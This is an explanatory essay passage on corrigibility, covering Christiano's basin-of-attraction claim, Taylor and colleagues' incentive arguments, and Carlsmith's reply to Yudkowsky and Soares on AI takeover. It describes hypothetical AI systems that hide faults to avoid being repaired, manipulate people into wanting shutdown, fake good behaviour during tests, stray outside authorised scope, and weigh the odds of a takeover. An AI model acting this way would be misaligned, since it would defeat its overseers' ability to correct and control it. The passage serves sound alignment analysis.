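The last step in Yudkowsky's fragility argument is that nothing restores a missing value once the AI is in charge. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, challenged that step in a comment on Katja Grace's doubts about fragility. He argued that an AI that sufficiently understood and respected people's wish for autonomy and control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its course, even if it had become powerful very quickly. In terms of Turner's reading of the original thesis, people would still be steering the future through the AI.

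An AI that behaves like this is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Suppose the household AI gives Ana's choices a weight of 0.2, although she would want 0.5. It concludes that her father should go to a nursing home, and asks her. She refuses, so it raises the weight and hires the weekend nurse. The error in its values has led only to an awkward conversation. But the AI must ask before it acts, because some actions would damage Ana's ability to object. If it gave her the bliss drug first, she would agree to anything. It therefore needs a fairly good idea of which actions would do such damage, even if it is badly wrong about what makes her happy.

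Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the stronger claim that a system which is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. If its developers want it to be easy to correct, and it is roughly trying to do what they want, it has a reason to point out its faults, explain its reasoning and help them build a better version. He compared the acceptable designs to a broad *basin of attraction*, a region from which a ball rolls to the same low point wherever it starts. Developers would only have to start somewhere in the basin and avoid leaving it.

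This toy calculation is not Christiano's, but it shows what his claim requires. Let e be how far a system is from full cooperation. Suppose each round of correction removes half of e, but the system's own faults conceal or create new errors of size e², so the next value is e/2 + e². A system that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.25 after three rounds and 0.08 after six, while one that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.97 after three. The boundary is 0.5, below which e shrinks and above which it grows. Christiano claims that the real boundary is far from full cooperation, but nobody has measured it.

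A small error in e also differs from a small error in q. If the household AI has the wrong q, it acts wrongly but can still tell Ana the truth about what it is doing. An error in its corrigibility may affect whether it tells her the truth. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a system understands that its programmers would repair a faulty objective, it has a natural incentive to hide the fault, because the repair would leave its present objective unfulfilled.

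Some proposals try to remove this incentive by making the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to consult them. According to Taylor and colleagues, the incentive returns as soon as the system becomes confidently wrong. In their example, a system that becomes certain people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure would seek enough resources to put as many people as possible on opiates. Rewarding an AI for shutting down on request creates a different incentive, which is to make people want to shut it down.

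Christiano's proposal is less exposed to this. He wants an AI to act more like a good assistant, who can be helpful without a theory of what the employer values, than like a system that estimates human values and then maximises the estimate. Yudkowsky thinks powerful minds tend not to behave like such an assistant, because avoiding correction and gaining resources help with almost any goal. He therefore doesn't expect an AI that is roughly open to correction to become more so over time.

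### When the people doing the correcting are wrong

A perfectly corrigible AI does what its correctors want, and their values may be poor. If Ana's brother controlled the household's corrigible AI and wanted their father's money, the AI might help him get it. A corrigible AI controlled by a dictator would be more obedient than any human official.

Decent correctors also have blind spots, as people in slave-owning societies often did. A population that sees nothing wrong won't correct its AI systems, so corrigibility fixes only the errors that somebody notices and objects to. The AI also influences what people object to. Ana's q drifted towards the AI's as she got used to its decisions, and in twenty years she may no longer want to correct it.

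These problems are serious, but they aren't specific to AI, and an AI with fixed values doesn't escape them, because the same people, with the same blind spots, would have chosen its values. Fixing the values preserves their mistakes, while a corrigible AI at least lets their successors change course. This defence fails if the first people who can correct the AI use it to prevent anyone from succeeding them.

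### Does restraint need to be exactly right?

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current methods can't produce an AI that is safe to trust with great power. According to the book, training leaves an AI with many strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. With so many drives, at least one is probably open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy. The book argues that a superintelligent AI would then take over and build a future that is worthless to people.

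Carlsmith replied the same year in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written in a personal capacity shortly before he joined the AI developer Anthropic. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile under extreme optimisation and that current training won't get values exactly right. He concludes that nobody should use current training to build what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign*, an AI trustworthy enough to shape the whole future without accepting any correction. He argues that developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

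He gives the example of two AI systems that will not lie to gain power. One cares about honesty. The other cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some strange cases. The second system is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it meets, and in a way that allows it to seize power. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, yet their friends can trust both.

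Carlsmith thinks following a rule such as "don't lie" is like classifying images. A program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still reliably recognise photographs of cats, but the same concept might go badly wrong in a search for the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person makes sure an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, without looking for the most honest action possible. So Carlsmith separates the fragility of value from what he calls the *fragility of corrigibility*, the claim that slightly wrong reasons for obeying lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He thinks the arguments for the first are underdeveloped and that there are hardly any for the second.

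The analogy is weakest when an AI also has an ambitious task. If an AI is told to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law, its search for money will tend to find profitable actions that its concept of breaking the law fails to cover. Carlsmith calls this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. Similarly, an AI that won't lie may find a way to mislead people that it doesn't classify as lying. The filter with ten holes failed for the same reason. The other obstacle is setting the strength of the AI's aversion to breaking rules. If the aversion is too weak, a large enough prize overcomes it, and if it is too strong, the AI becomes too timid to be useful.

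Carlsmith answers that an aversion to attempting takeover can be combined with limits on the AI's chance of success. Take the earlier AI that values a successful takeover at 1 and a world run by humans at 0.05, and so attempts takeover whenever its chance of success is above 5%. If it also dislikes the attempt itself by 0.5, its chance must be above 55%. Developers who keep its chances low, by limiting what it can reach and watching what it does, can therefore rely on a moderate aversion. If takeover is almost certain to succeed, the aversion has to be nearly as large as the value of a successful takeover. Carlsmith thinks that the book assumes near-certain success throughout, and that the first systems people build won't have such high chances.

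In reply to the comparison with today's mostly well-behaved systems, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could raise an AI's intelligence only where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it such opportunities. This works only if the AI doesn't fake good behaviour during the tests, and he is very worried that it might.

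Yudkowsky has also said that the book relies little on the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to produce values that are almost right. He expects an AI to learn some things roughly right in training and then to prefer something entirely different once it has more options. If he is right, Carlsmith's tolerance for small errors is irrelevant, because the errors will be large. Carlsmith accepts much of this pessimism. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power is extremely dangerous, and he wants to do so only briefly, with systems of intermediate ability that could help researchers find something better.

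His hopes depend on those systems following instructions about as reliably as chatbots did in 2025. If a developer's tests found a more capable model straying outside the scope its users had authorised, that would count against his hopes, because staying within scope is very close to the property he wants. But the result alone wouldn't be evidence of a grab for power, because a model can fail such a test by editing a file that nobody asked it to touch, which is very different from resisting shutdown.

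The developer could respond by holding the model back, which wouldn't require the model's cooperation. Christiano's claim is about a harder case, in which the system understands its own faults better than its developers do and they need its help to find them.

### Would restrained systems survive competition?

Restraint makes an agent less effective. As Carlsmith says, an agent that can't break the law will find it harder to make money than one that can, at least where the second could get away with it. The size of the loss matters a great deal. Suppose two equally rich firms reinvest everything they earn, and one uses an unrestrained AI that returns 10% a year. If the other uses a restrained AI that returns 9.5%, it will still be about 80% as rich as its rival after fifty years. If its AI returns 5%, it will be about 10% as rich. Quantilizers would lose little in work that people already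 do fairly well, like planning Ana's week, and much more where nobody has tried the best strategies.

Competition could also push a developer to loosen its own system's restraint. In the table of settings for q, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 gains 0.45 points that customers can see but also makes the risk, which is hidden from them, ten times larger. A developer under pressure has a reason to keep lowering q, and nothing discourages it in years when the risk doesn't lead to harm.

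Customers exert some pressure the other way, because they want AI systems that do as they are told. Carlsmith thinks the commercial demand for AI that pursues long-term results is mostly a demand for AI that follows instructions to pursue them. A firm that sold Ana an AI which moved her father without asking would lose her business. This pressure is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, since a customer may be pleased with an AI that quietly cheats a competitor.

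A different kind of pressure might come from inconsistency in the AI's own preferences, which Armstrong expected to make an agent drift. An AI that refuses to lie today, even though the refusal will lead it to tell five lies later, isn't maximising any simple goal over time, and some researchers expect capable agents to outgrow such habits. Carlsmith doubts that the theorems behind this expectation apply to how an agent behaves over time. He also thinks inconsistency could matter little compared with other things that determine success. Among people, charm and energy seem to matter much more than perfectly consistent preferences.

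The hardest case is a world where attack is easier than defence. One unrestrained AI that serves a ruthless owner could then defeat any number of restrained ones, and people would be safe only under a benevolent sovereign or an enforced limit on what anyone may build. Carlsmith thinks nobody has adequately defended the assumption that attack is easier. If it turns out to be true, he would ask corrigible superintelligent systems for help, and they could consider the enforced limit as one option.
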